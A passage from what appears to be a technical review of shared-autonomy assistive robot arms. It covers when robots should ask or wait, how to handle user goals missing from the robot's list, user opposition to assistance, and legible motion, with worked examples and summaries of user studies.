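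Participants pressed significantly fewer buttons with the head array when they could ask for a revealing mode. With the joystick, they made fewer manual switches, but their presses of the request button offset the reduction. Completion times did not differ significantly. Participants succeeded in 148 of 160 trials (92.5%) when they could request a mode and in 94 of 96 (97.9%) when they could not. Thirteen of the 14 failures happened in the pouring task. There were too few failures to show that the requests caused them, but there is also no sign that the requests made success more likely.

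It is also unclear whether better inference explains the saving in button presses. The robot's average share of control rose only from 0.25 to 0.27, which was not a significant difference. Some of the saving may have come from skipping modes, because a request jumps directly to one mode, while a person using the head array has to cycle through as many as seven. Some participants also left the chosen mode immediately without moving the arm, so the robot learned nothing from the switch.

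The survey was more favourable. Participants rated their agreement that the chosen modes made the task easier at an average of 4.88 out of 7, and they preferred having the request button to switching every mode themselves. All of them found it more useful with the head array. This fits the purpose of the method, because the robot can infer less about the goal from each input when the interface allows fewer movements at once.

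### Asking and waiting

Sometimes the easiest way for a robot to learn the user's goal is to ask. When two cups are in a line, the robot can learn more from the answer to one question than from a sidestep. But asking interrupts the user, which Javdani and colleagues wanted to avoid. More recently, researchers have tried to determine when a question is worth the interruption.

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) uses the entropy of the goal probabilities, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when one goal is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The robot asks when

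H > C × log(number of goals)

where H is the entropy and C is the cost of interrupting at that moment. Dividing both sides by the logarithm puts the uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1. In the two-cup example, it is 1 before the first push, then 0.89, 0.66 and 0.40 after the first, second and third. If C is 0.5, the robot would ask at any point up to the second push but not after the third.

When the list is longer, the robot looks for a question that will reduce its uncertainty whatever the person replies. With four equally likely cups, asking whether the person wants one of the two on the left always rules out two cups, while asking about a single cup usually rules out only one.

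This rule depends on how uncertain the robot is, but not on whether that uncertainty affects what it should do next. If both cups are ahead of the hand, the robot can usefully move forward without knowing which one the person wants. Asking at that point interrupts the person for information the robot doesn't need yet and may soon get from the joystick. Asking becomes more useful where the routes to the cups separate.

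*PACT* (2026) proposes a score for the trade-off between helping correctly and asking few questions. The score is the share of steps at which the robot helped correctly, divided by 1 plus the average number of questions per step. A robot that helps correctly at 7 of 10 steps without asking anything scores 0.70. A robot that helps correctly at all 10 scores 0.77 if it asks three questions, but only 0.67 if it asks five.

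This is a demanding standard. Suppose the robot can't tell which of two cups the person wants. Asking would raise its chance of being right from 50% to 100%, which adds half a correct step on average. If the robot already scores 0.70 without questions, asking would lower its score, because a question has to add more than 0.70 of a correct step to raise it. The score also counts every mistake equally, although a question before pouring hot water is worth more than one before picking up a block.

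Several recent systems use a language model, sometimes one that also interprets images, to judge whether the situation is clear enough. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), the model scores each possible behaviour by how well its outcome would fit the person's instruction. The scores must add up to 1, and none may be exactly 0 or 1. If the instruction is ambiguous, the system uses a further prompt to generate a single question that lays out the options. Like the cap of 0.95 that Fu and colleagues put on their probabilities, the ban on 0 and 1 prevents the most extreme scores but doesn't make the others accurate.

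In other situations the robot should wait because no action would be right. *Proactive Robot Assistance via Event-Driven Reasoning over State Changes* (2026) includes 60 such test cases. In some, the person is completing an equation with blocks, but none of the available blocks fits. In others, there is a scoop but nothing suitable to use it on. The study also includes ambiguous scenes with several reasonable actions, where either waiting or taking one of those actions counts as correct.

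Versions of the system that received information about an implicit request acted more often when the evidence was ambiguous. The version that reasoned from changes in the scene was more selective, and its responses were appropriate about as often when helping was optional. But its planner still sometimes committed to an action when the scene didn't contain enough evidence, even though it had the option to wait. The system's median delay at its default setting is also 8.93 seconds, which is too slow to replace an assistant that responds to each push of a joystick.

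Hedging works better when the goals share a useful first movement and the person is steering anyway. A question makes more sense when the routes separate, a mistake would be serious and the person is free to answer. Revealing movements suit people who can't easily answer or whose interface conveys little, as long as the detour is short. If no action on the list fits the evidence, the robot should wait. These recommendations follow mainly from how the methods work, since none of these experiments compared hedging with questions on the same task.

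All of these approaches depend on the robot detecting its own uncertainty. When the hedging system was almost certain that the simulated user wanted the front bottle, an entropy rule would not have made it ask a question, nor would a confidence threshold have made it wait.

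## When the user's goal is not on the assistant's list

Most of the assistants in the previous sections choose from a fixed set of goals. If the person's goal isn't in the set, the assistant can't infer it, however clearly the person steers. The assistant can still become confident in a wrong goal, because Bayes' rule makes the probabilities of the listed goals add up to 1. Evidence against one listed goal therefore raises the probabilities of the others, even if the evidence fits none of them well.

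Suppose both cups are 30 centimetres ahead of the hand, with cup A 28 centimetres to the left and cup B 28 centimetres to the right, as in the hedging example. A spoon lies 20 centimetres to the left of cup A. The person wants the spoon, but the robot's list contains only the cups. Under the steering model from the earlier examples, with β at 2, one push straight towards the spoon gives cup A a probability of 0.91, compared with 0.87 for a push straight towards cup A. The push towards the spoon gives cup A a higher probability because it points further away from cup B.

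An assistant that picks the wrong goal from a complete list can usually recover, since further input tends to favour the right goal. But when the user wants a spoon and the list contains only two cups, further pushes towards the spoon only move probability between the cups, and a second push raises the probability of cup A to 0.99. A higher threshold for acting would delay the mistake by a push or two, and hedging would still consider only the two cups. To avoid the error, the assistant needs either a better list or a way to detect that nothing on the list fits.

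Missing goals also cause trouble on real robots. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2025), 18 people steered a robot arm with a game controller. The assistant hindered and frustrated them when its list of objects was incomplete or inaccurate. Instead of using Bayes' rule, it scored each object by how well the person's command pointed towards it and how close the robot's hand was, with more weight on closeness. The assistant can therefore steer the arm towards a listed object near the real target, even though its scores are not probabilities that add up to 1.

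### Checking whether any goal fits

Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, developed an assistant that returns control when no listed goal explains the person's movement. In the two-cup example, β is a constant. Zurek and colleagues instead estimate it separately for each goal from what the person does, and treat it as the robot's confidence that the goal explains the movement:

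confidence = (number of time steps × dimensions of the action) ÷ (2 × (λ + wasted cost))

The wasted cost is the cost of the movement so far plus the lowest possible cost of finishing, minus the lowest possible cost of the whole task. It measures the same kind of detour that Dragan and Srinivasa's memory-based predictor penalises. The constant λ keeps the estimate finite when the wasted cost is zero. The formula includes the number of steps because small steering errors accumulate over time, even when the robot has the right goal.

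The assistant's share of control, α, is 0 when its confidence in the most likely goal is 1 or less, and 1 − 1/confidence when its confidence is higher.

For example, after ten steps of movement in three dimensions, the person might have wasted 20 units of cost if the goal is cup A and 60 if it is cup B. Without λ, the confidence is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75 for cup A and 30 ÷ 120 = 0.25 for cup B. Both are below 1, so the person keeps full control. A method that fixes β at 1 and only compares the cups would give odds of about e⁴⁰ to 1 in favour of cup A, a probability of practically 1. If the person had wasted only 5 units on the way to cup A, the confidence would be 3 and the robot would take two thirds of the control.

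Zurek and colleagues found the same contrast when they simulated an efficient movement towards an unlisted goal. The probability of one listed goal quickly rose to 1, so an assistant that set α by probability would have taken full control. But confidence in each listed goal stayed low enough to leave the person in charge.

### The user study

The study took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, so its 11 participants steered a simulated arm with a keyboard. In one task, they moved the arm to a goal on the robot's list. In another, they moved it to an unlisted goal, and in a third, they poured out a cup at an unlisted place. They did each task without assistance, with the confidence-aware assistant, and with a blending assistant that took more control as the hand approached the predicted goal.

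Participants then taught the robot the two missing tasks by demonstrating each one five times. The system used inverse reinforcement learning to find a cost function that made their movements look efficient. It added the new tasks to its list, and participants repeated them with its help.

The table gives the results for the confidence-aware assistant. Effort is the number of key presses, and error is the deviation from a path that participants saw beforehand.

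| Task | Compared with blending | Compared with no assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Listed goal | No worse | Less effort and error |
| Unlisted tasks, before learning | Less effort and error | About the same |
| Unlisted goal, after learning | Not the main comparison | Less effort, similar error |
| Unlisted pouring task, after learning | Not the main comparison | Less effort, more efficient movement |

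Before the robot had learned the unlisted tasks, it helped by not interfering. Participants still rated every method poorly on these tasks, which is unsurprising because returning control leaves the person with all the difficulties of direct teleoperation.

The blending assistant produced more efficient movement than the others in the pouring task, but Zurek and colleagues attribute this to the assistant forcing users to the wrong goal and preventing them from pouring. Researchers who measured only efficiency could have rated this as successful help.

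In both unlisted tasks, the person's route passed near a listed goal, where the blending assistant took over. The study therefore shows how much harm a missing goal can do in an unfavourable layout, but not how often people would meet one. People also steered a simulated arm with a keyboard, which leaves out much of the difficulty of steering a real one.

The method has two disadvantages for the people who most need assistance. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that a user who wants a listed goal but gives very noisy input may appear to be doing something new, so the robot would withdraw its help. To teach the robot a missing goal, the person must also complete the task by direct teleoperation, which may be what they find difficult.

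### False matches and false alarms

The confidence estimate comes from research on robots that learn how a person wants a task done. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a woman who pushes a robot arm to keep it farther from her body. The robot's model includes distance from the table but not from people. Her push happens to lower the arm, so the robot learns to move closer to the table.

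Their solution is to consider how much effort the push took. If she had wanted the arm lower, she could have pushed straight down. A mostly sideways push is an inefficient way to lower the arm, so the robot should learn little from it.

The same team tested how well a robot can detect such gaps in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020). Twelve people guided a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot could explain their movements by efficiency, closeness to the table, or distance from the laptop. When participants tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right explanation. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a goal that was not in its model, the robot had low confidence in every explanation.

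The method failed when participants started from a different position. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body now also avoided the laptop. After seeing one such path, the robot became highly confident that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Its confidence fell when it used all 12 demonstrations, because participants had ignored the laptop in others, but a robot that has to help during a single reach doesn't have 12 demonstrations to compare.

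The spoon beside cup A causes the same problem. When the hand has moved 20 centimetres towards the spoon, reaching cup A by that route would involve a detour of only about 1.3 centimetres. After 40 centimetres, the detour would be 9.6 centimetres. The whole reach is about 57 centimetres, so the mismatch becomes obvious only in the last part of the movement.

False alarms also occur. In another task, participants had to keep the cup close to the table, a goal that the robot's model did include. The model predicted that they would lower the cup immediately, but most lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration did not clearly identify what they wanted. Bobu and colleagues say that their method can't tell whether the model lacks the right explanation or makes a wrong assumption about how people move.

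In a further experiment, 12 participants corrected the robot by pushing it during a task. Estimating its confidence brought the robot significantly closer to the desired movement when they corrected something outside its model, but made no significant difference when they corrected something in the model. If its model could not explain a push, the robot had low confidence, learned little from the push and largely kept its old plan, so people might have to keep pushing to get what they wanted. Zurek and colleagues later chose the opposite response to low confidence.

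### Letting a language model extend the list

A robot that detects that the user's goal is missing from its list can limit the harm, but it can help only if the goal is added. Belsare and colleagues built the list from a camera on the robot's wrist, treating every object the camera detected as a possible goal. Participants did about as well with this assistant as with one that had the complete list. However, the method relies on the camera software to count the objects correctly, and the experimenters still had to supply the places where people could put things down. A list of visible objects also leaves out what someone may want to do with them, such as pouring.

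Fu and colleagues use a language model to propose actions as well as objects. The model receives a description of the scene and a history of completed and rejected goals, and outputs possible goals such as opening the oven. Once the person has opened it, the next list might include putting food inside. Fu and colleagues describe this as a particle filter, which tracks something hidden with a changing set of weighted guesses. Each guess is a goal, and the person's joystick inputs change its weight by Bayes' rule.

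To decide how many goals to consider, the system asks the language model for many proposals in parallel and groups those that mean the same thing. It goes through them one at a time until their estimated coverage reaches 0.95:

coverage = 1 − (number of goals proposed exactly once ÷ total number of proposals)

Suppose the first proposal is to pick up the spoon, and of the next 19, 12 are for cup A and 7 are for cup B. After the twentieth proposal, coverage is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95, and the system stops. It then drops any goal proposed only once, which removes the spoon. Cup A gets a starting probability of 12/19, or 0.63, and cup B gets 7/19, or 0.37.

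A coverage figure of 95% therefore means that the language model's next proposal has an estimated 95% chance of repeating an earlier one, not that the list has a 95% chance of containing the person's goal. If the model never proposes the spoon, coverage can reach 100% without it. The formula would also give 100% after just two identical proposals, so the system needs a reasonable minimum number of proposals for the estimate to be informative.

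The cap of 0.95 on the probability of any goal doesn't solve this problem either, because the remaining 0.05 belongs to the other goals on the list, and the robot starts to help at 0.8 anyway. The cap helps more when the person switches between listed goals. If the person in the original two-cup example pushed ten times towards cup A and then switched to cup B, a capped robot would favour cup B after four equally clear pushes, while an uncapped one would need more than ten.

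Under a separate rule for missing goals, the robot withholds help if the person's input points more than 90 degrees away from the robot's action for every listed goal. The language model can use this mismatch when it makes new proposals. But a push towards the spoon points only 15 degrees away from cup A, so the rule would not apply. With only the two cups listed, it would apply to pushes in about a quarter of horizontal directions. If the language model added a goal directly behind the hand, every horizontal direction would be within 90 degrees of a listed goal, so the rule would never apply to a horizontal push.

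More proposals can therefore make a missing goal harder to detect. Bobu and colleagues identified the same difficulty in robots that learn from demonstrations, where a more expressive model makes it more likely that some wrong explanation fits. In the spoon example, the best protection in Fu and colleagues' system is still its low α.

### More goals, more rivals

Adding the right goal to the list helps even when the robot can't identify it immediately. If the list includes the spoon and all three objects start out equally likely, one push towards the spoon gives it a probability of 0.49, cup A 0.46 and cup B 0.05. Without the spoon on the list, cup A had 0.91. Including the spoon gives the robot a reason to wait, ask or move in a direction that suits both the spoon and cup A.

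But a longer list usually takes longer to narrow down. In the original example, two pushes raised cup A above 0.8. With ten equally likely goals, it would take five pushes, if each favoured cup A over the other nine as clearly as it favoured A over B. Some goals, such as picking up a cup to drink from it and picking it up to wash it, would remain tied however long the person pushed, because they begin with the same reach.

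*CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by using an image-and-text model both to propose possible goals and to choose between them. If someone moves a jar of pasta towards a laptop and a cooking pot, the model can infer that they want to pour the pasta into the pot, even if the laptop is closer. The system queries the model several times in parallel and offers help only when enough of the answers agree. Removing this check increased false predictions.

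Thirteen people used CASPER to control a mobile robot in tasks with several plausible goals at each step. They succeeded in 88.9% of trials, compared with 76.4% under direct teleoperation. Two older prediction methods, one based on distance and the other on Bayes' rule, succeeded in 40.3% and 45.0%, even though Liu and colleagues gave them CASPER's guess about the type of action and left them only the object to select. Choosing among plausible goals can thus be hard enough that assistance is worse than none. Agreement between a model's answers is an imperfect safeguard, because the model may repeat the same mistake.

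Fu and colleagues measured how often their system and CASPER inferred the right goal in a user study. Their figure combines cases where the goal was missing from the list with cases where the system chose the wrong goal from the list, so readers can't tell from it how much open-ended proposals reduced the first error or increased the second.

People may also infer goals by thinking of a few possibilities and checking them against what they see. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) asked participants to guess which word someone was spelling with lettered blocks. They tested a model that proposed words from familiar letter patterns and then checked them. It predicted people's guesses better than exact inference over hundreds of words did. The model was about as accurate as exact inference and used a fraction of the computation, but it also reproduced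 people's mistakes when the first letters suggested the wrong word.

A language model that proposes goals based on the scene can make the same kind of mistake. Fu and colleagues mention putting a sponge in a microwave as a possible but unlikely goal. If someone wants to disinfect a sponge this way, the robot may keep proposing to wash the plates.

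## Users working against the assistant

When a robot arm moves toward the wrong cup, the user can push the joystick the other way. The robot can measure this opposing input, meaning any user command that points against its own action, while it is still moving. But people also push against a robot that has the right goal, and some learn to steer in ways that reveal little about where they want the hand to go.

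### Measuring opposition

The simplest measure is the dot product of the user's command and the assistant's action. It multiplies the two speeds in each direction of movement and adds up the results. The total is positive when the two point broadly the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and negative when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees.

The dot product of the user's and the assistant's commands can hide a conflict in one direction. Suppose the user steers ahead at 8 centimetres per second and right at 6, while the assistant steers ahead at 8 and left at 6. The dot product is 64 − 36 = 28, which looks like agreement, although the two commands oppose each other sideways. Javdani and colleagues plotted each direction separately, as well as the dot product, when they examined individual trials from their grasping study.

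Another measure compares the user's command with what the robot actually does. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, define a disagreement angle:

angle = arctan2(|executed action × user input|, executed action · user input)

Here × is the cross product and · is the dot product. The angle is 0 degrees when the robot moves exactly as commanded and 180 degrees when it moves the opposite way. Collier and colleagues propose this angle as a running estimate of one part of the sense of agency.

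The two measures can give very different results for the same push. If the person steers right and the assistant steers left at the same speed, the dot product is equally negative at every blending weight α, but the angle depends on which way the hand moves. It is 0 degrees when α is 0.1, because the hand still moves right, and 180 degrees when α is 0.8, because the hand moves left.

Bowman and Zhang (2023), in *Dimension-Specific Shared Autonomy for Handling Disagreement in Telemanipulation*, use a related measure, the share of executed actions that point less than 90 degrees away from the user's command. If both commands have the same speed and α is below 0.5, this share is always 100%, even for a user who opposes the robot at every moment. A high value means that the robot rarely overrules the user, but it does not prove that the user likes the help.

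Users sometimes steer against the assistant's action without objecting to it. Their hand may have a tremor, or they may have overshot and be coming back. Averaging the input over a second or so, as Fu and colleagues do before they score it, removes much of the tremor but not steering habits, such as moving the arm one joint at a time. The best check is to record the same person doing the same task without assistance. If they make the same movements then, they were probably not reacting to the robot.

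### What it takes to override the robot

Under ordinary blending, the executed action is (1 − α) × user input + α × assistant action. If both commands are at full speed in opposite directions and α is 0.8, the hand moves at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of full speed in the assistant's direction. The user can stop the hand only with an opposing command α ÷ (1 − α) times as strong as the assistant's, and can reverse it only with a stronger one.

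| Blending weight (α) | Result of equal and opposite commands | Push needed to stop the hand, relative to the assistant's command |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 of full speed, the user's way | 0.11 times |
| 0.25 | 0.5 of full speed, the user's way | 0.33 times |
| 0.5 | Standstill | Equal |
| 0.8 | 0.6 of full speed, the assistant's way | 4 times |
| 0.9 | 0.8 of full speed, the assistant's way | 9 times |

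However, a joystick's range is limited. If pushing it all the way commands the same speed as the assistant, a user can't reverse the hand by pushing back once α is above 0.5. At 0.8, they can turn it at most about 14 degrees away from the assistant's course. Aronson and Short likewise conclude from their mathematical analysis that some movements are impossible whatever the user does. Above 0.5, the user can regain control only if the push also changes the robot's estimate of the goal or its share of control.

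Pushing against the assistant has a different effect in systems that don't average the two commands. The hedging system of Javdani and colleagues adds its own movement to the user's command, so an equal and opposite push cancels that movement and a stronger one overcomes it. Collier and colleagues blend only the direction and take the speed from the joystick. If a user of their system pushed directly against the assistant at an α of 0.8, pushing harder would move the arm faster in the assistant's direction. To stop the arm, the user would have to let go of the joystick.

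Dragan and Srinivasa's proof that blending can't leave the hand permanently stuck rests on the fact that only an adversarial arbitration rule could keep it there. The hand stands still when

(1 − α) × user input + α × assistant action = 0

Suppose that no input could free it, so the equation held for every push the user might try. Then for every push,

assistant action = −k × user input, where k = (1 − α) ÷ α

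To cancel every push from the user, the assistant would have to pull in the opposite direction with equal strength, left when the user pushes right and down when the user pushes up. An assistant heading for a cup doesn't behave like this, because the cup stays where it is when the user changes direction. If the assistant pulls left and the user pushes up instead of right, the hand moves up and to the left.

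The theorem guarantees that some input will move the hand, but not that the hand will go where the user wants or that the assistant won't pull it back a moment later. Suppose full speed is 10 centimetres per second and α is 0.8. If the user has to push back for one second before the robot yields, the hand will have travelled 6 centimetres the wrong way, and the user will still have to bring it back.

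### When the robot has the wrong goal

Dragan and Srinivasa ran an experiment with deliberately wrong predictions. When the aggressive assistant moved towards the wrong object, people quickly moved against it. This lowered the robot's confidence, and it began to follow them. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore consider this kind of error easy for the user to correct, despite the lost time.

Researchers have also suggested that the robot could detect a user's opposition early by taking the dot product of its planned and actual movements. The two agree when the robot is in control but diverge if the user is pulling the hand elsewhere.

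The remedy works because pushing away from the wrong object also brings the hand closer to the right one. The remedy is less reliable if the user's goal is not on the list.

### When the robot has the right goal but takes the wrong path

In the grasping study by Javdani and colleagues, some users opposed the robot for a different reason. The ten participants all had experience in robotics, but none had used the system before. One joystick moved the hand horizontally, the other moved it up and down, and a button closed it. After practising, each participant picked up the canteen, the block and the cup once with hedging and once with blending, for 60 trials in total. Half the participants started with hedging and half with blending.

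Participants were significantly faster with hedging than with blending (p = 0.006) and used significantly less joystick input (p = 0.021). The advantage was largest in the trials that took longest with blending. But participants' average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hedging), and they rated blending slightly higher as a system they would like to use (4.9 compared with 4.1). Neither preference result was statistically significant, so the study shows at most a trend towards preferring blending.

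The difference in perceived control was clearer. Participants agreed more strongly that they felt in control with blending than with hedging (p = 0.007). Their ratings of whether the robot did what they wanted differed less, which suggests that some people felt they had lost control even though the robot was moving as they wished. One participant admitted to being faster with hedging but added, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own." Others said that they had to compensate for the robot's movements, or that they disliked hedging at first but came to prefer it slightly.

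Participants weren't told how either system worked, but they could easily tell the two apart because only the hedging robot moved from the start. Their ratings may therefore reflect surprise at a robot that moves early as well as the quality of its help. Javdani and colleagues think that more practice or an explanation might have changed participants' preferences.

In the recorded trials, some users who preferred the hedging system let the robot do most of the work and gave only enough input to direct it to the right object. Users who preferred blending often pushed against the hedging robot.

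One explanation is that the robot was hedging towards objects these users didn't want. To check this, Javdani and colleagues took the recorded joystick input from one trial, by a user who preferred blending, and calculated what the assistant would have done at each moment if it had known the true goal. The user's input still opposed the assistant at times. They concluded that the robot's cost function didn't accomplish the task the way the user wanted. The failure remained after the inference error was removed, so the known-goal test points to an action error.

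This is suggestive evidence from a single trial. Javdani and colleagues did not rerun the trial with the user, who might have steered differently if the robot had headed for the right object from the start. The hand had also reached its positions with the original assistance, and a robot that knew the goal might never have taken it there. Some of the opposition could have been to the robot's speed, because a person who wants to approach a cup slowly will push against a robot that approaches it fast, even on the same path. The user was still faster with hedging than with blending, so the assistance could save time despite this opposition.

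Bowman and Zhang explain how such conflicts arise without a mistake on either side. An operator may bring the hand close to an object, then turn the hand, then adjust the fingers, while a robot that takes the shortest route does several of these things at once. In their simulation, the user and the standard controller were aiming for the same object, but the user tended to move along one axis before the other, and the controller forced the hand sideways too early.

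### When the robot undoes small corrections

The clearest case of a robot undoing people's corrections comes from the feeding experiment. The camera software sometimes got a bite's location slightly wrong, and users tried to correct the fork's position. The hedging system could not account for this and kept moving the fork back to the wrong position against the user's input.

Some users managed to correct the position despite the system's resistance. Javdani and colleagues believe this is why people succeeded slightly more often with hedging than the robot did with full autonomy, although that difference was not significant. Hedging did have a significantly higher success rate than direct teleoperation (p = 0.021).

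The robot resists these corrections even near the target, where its pull is weaker. Within the zone of reduced cost, the pull is roughly proportional to the distance from the target's estimated position, like the force of a spring. If the zone is 5 centimetres wide and the bite is 1 centimetre from the estimated position, the user has to push steadily at a fifth of the robot's full speed to hold the fork over the bite. If they relax, the fork drifts back towards the estimated position.

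Telling the robot which bite the person wants would not help, because it has already identified the right one. It needs a better estimate of the position, or it needs to stop pulling when the user keeps correcting it. The faulty position is an action error, but letting a 1-centimetre error become a continuing struggle is also an interaction-design error. Javdani and colleagues suggest that the robot detect such corrections and reduce its help.

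Blending can make small corrections even harder, since many systems give the robot most control near the goal. Bowman and Zhang's standard controller is an example. It sets

α = 1 − erf(remaining distance ÷ distance at the start)

where erf is the error function, a curve that rises from 0 towards 1. At the start, α is 0.16. Halfway to the goal it is 0.48, and with a tenth of the distance left it is 0.89. At that point, the user has to push about eight times as hard as the robot to stop it, just when they are likely to want small adjustments. The controller also takes over the rotation of the hand because the hand is close to the right place, even if the user hasn't started to turn it yet. Bowman and Zhang describe how operators then make drastic changes when they had intended subtle ones.

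### Yielding to the user

A robot can treat a user's opposition as evidence and either revise its estimate of the goal or reduce its share of control.

In the two-cup example, the probability of cup A is 0.83 after two pushes. With the cups 86 degrees apart and β at 2, one push directly away from cup A outweighs both earlier pushes and lowers this to 0.43, so the robot now rates cup B as more likely. This is right if the person wants cup B. But if they want cup A and are backing away to approach it from the other side, the robot's next movement will be worse than the one they objected to.

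Reducing α is safer because the robot doesn't need to infer why the person is pushing. The user gets more control whether the problem is the goal, the path or a badly located bite. But, as with Zurek and colleagues' confidence estimate, the robot may mistake a tremor for an objection and withdraw its help.

Bowman and Zhang's method reduces the robot's share separately for each direction of movement and each axis of rotation. It calculates two values of α for each, one based on how far the robot has got and the other on how far the person's own hand has got. It then chooses a value between them:

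α = value from the person's hand + willingness × (value from the robot − value from the person's hand)

Willingness is an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how ready the user is to accept help in that direction, based on how their speed is changing. If the robot's value is 0.8 and the user's is 0.3, α is 0.3 when willingness is 0 and 0.55 when willingness is 0.5. The robot can therefore keep helping with the position of the hand while leaving the rotation mostly to the user.

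Ten people tested this by moving one hand in front of a camera to make a robot pick up kitchen utensils and put them in a bin. Each did nine runs with the new method and nine with the standard controller. Both controllers knew the goal, but Bowman and Zhang added noise to its position, so users had to correct the robot. With the new method, the robot's movements matched the users' commands significantly better (p < 0.001), and people finished significantly faster (p = 0.014). The success rate was also higher, but not significantly (p = 0.092).

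Agreement improved partly because a robot with a smaller share of control automatically follows the user's command more closely, so the time saving is better evidence that the method helps. With the standard controller, users' movements were more concentrated around where they had to pick up the utensils, which Bowman and Zhang interpret as a sign that users were fighting the robot there. They acknowledge that success rates were low with both methods and that a single value of α may be better for simple interfaces or tasks with little rotation.

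Collier and colleagues' disagreement angle could provide a simpler trigger. In their study of 24 people, the angle was larger in trials where participants reported a weaker sense of agency. They propose monitoring it during a task but did not test a robot that adjusts its help in response. If such a robot reduced α whenever the angle was large, the angle would shrink even if the person still disagreed just as much, and restoring α in response would restart the conflict. The dot product of the user's command and the assistant's action avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on α.

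In the recent paper *Towards Shared Control in Clutter*, Welser, Quere and colleagues (2026) adjust assistance based on how cluttered the scene is, rather than starting from the user's behaviour. This could make a robot more cautious where conflicts are likely, but it can't show whether a particular user is objecting.

An assistant may also do better by not always yielding to the user. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that models how people adapt to it and tries to guide them to a more effective strategy, sometimes against their preference. In an experiment, human-robot teams performed better with this robot than with one that strictly followed participants' preferences, and participants' trust in the robot remained high.

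Whether a robot should yield to a user who resists it depends on what they disagree about. If two routes lead to the same cup and the user has picked the slower one, the robot may help by briefly persisting with the faster one. If the user wants a different cup, no route to the first one helps. A robot that can't tell from a push on the joystick which case it faces has more reason to yield, particularly when a mistake would be hard to undo.

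### Users who learn to steer the assistant

People who use an assistant for a while notice the robot doing things they didn't command and learn to use those actions. *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (Aronson and Short, 2024) therefore describes the assistance as a part of the machine that the user controls.

The test was a computer game in which 24 people, mostly students, used arrow keys to steer a spiked ball into moving bubbles. The ball was hard to control because it could cross the window in less than a second. Everyone played for a minute under direct control, a minute with α at 0.5, and a minute with α at 1, where their key presses only influenced which bubble the computer inferred as the goal. Participants popped more bubbles with each increase in assistance. They spent less time pressing keys when α was 1 than under direct control, but not significantly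 less when it was 0.5.

Players also reported that under direct control they used tricks such as moving along diagonals or lining up several bubbles. With α at 0.5, many steered roughly toward a cluster and left the details to the computer. This is a sensible way to play, but it is poor evidence of which bubble they wanted, because a person aiming at the middle of a cluster may have no particular bubble in mind.

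In a second study, in a public space, people steered a robot to pick up a cup while the assistance drove it towards wrong goals. They still reached the cup by correcting its course. People can evidently learn to compensate for bad help, at least in a simple task, so a high success rate doesn't show that the assistant's guesses were right.

Users can also benefit from exaggerating. In the two-cup layout, a push straight towards cup A gives that cup a probability of 0.87, while a push to the left gives it 0.94 because it points further away from cup B. Someone who notices this could push left until the robot takes over. This backfires if the list also contains the spoon to the left of cup A, because the same push then gives the spoon a probability of 0.57 and cup A 0.41. A push straight towards cup A would have kept it slightly ahead of the spoon, at 0.48 to 0.45.

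Other users withhold input. In the grasping study, one participant who preferred hedging never used the joystick in one direction during any of the three hedging trials, because the robot always moved towards all the objects in that direction. This saved effort and did no harm, since the movement suited every goal. But it gives the robot less evidence about the user's goal, and without any input, the robot can't tell whether the person is satisfied, is undecided or has given up.

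A lack of opposition is therefore weak evidence that the person agrees, or even that they know who is in control. When the aggressive robot took over and happened to do what they intended, some of Dragan and Srinivasa's participants followed its movement with their own arm and thought they were steering it.

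## When users cannot tell what the assistant intends

Some participants mistook the robot's movement for their own, which did no harm because the robot was doing what they wanted. Others distrusted the aggressive mode after seeing it fail, and told Dragan and Srinivasa that they couldn't tell from the robot's motion whether it was right.

A user who cannot tell what the robot intends may yield to it when it is heading for the wrong cup, or resist it when it is heading for the right one. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a less visible problem. Users keep steering after the robot has inferred their goal because they cannot tell that it has, so they do work the robot could have done alone.

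The robot's planner may have contributed to the confusion in the 2012 study. It minimised the total change in the robot's joint angles, which does not necessarily move the hand in a straight line. Dragan and Srinivasa did not test whether another kind of path would have been clearer, but they concluded that assistance should be "intent-transparent" as well as quick.

### Legible and predictable motion

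Legibility is how quickly and surely an observer can tell the assistant's goal from its behaviour. Predictability is how well the behaviour matches what an observer would expect if they already knew the goal. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, separated the two by the direction of the observer's inference:

legibility depends on P(goal | path so far)

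predictability depends on P(path | goal)

If only one goal could explain a movement, a predictable path is also legible. The two come apart when several goals could explain it.

Suppose two cups are 30 centimetres ahead of a robot's hand, with cup A 5 centimetres to the left and cup B 5 centimetres to the right. The robot is going to cup A. It could move straight there, or first swing out to a point 12 centimetres to the left and 15 ahead. A person watching infers the robot's goal in the same way that the memory-based predictor described earlier infers a person's. The table gives the probability the person assigns to cup A if both cups start out equally likely and s, which sets how strongly detours count against a goal, is 5 centimetres.

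| Distance moved forward | P(cup A), straight path | P(cup A), bent path |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 cm | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| 15 cm | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| 22.5 cm | 0.69 | 0.81 |

The straight path to cup A is nearly as good a way of reaching cup B, so an observer learns little about the robot's goal until late in the movement. The bent path is more legible because it takes the hand away from cup B. But it is 35.8 centimetres long instead of 30.4, and an observer who knew the robot wanted cup A would consider it only about a third as probable as the straight path.

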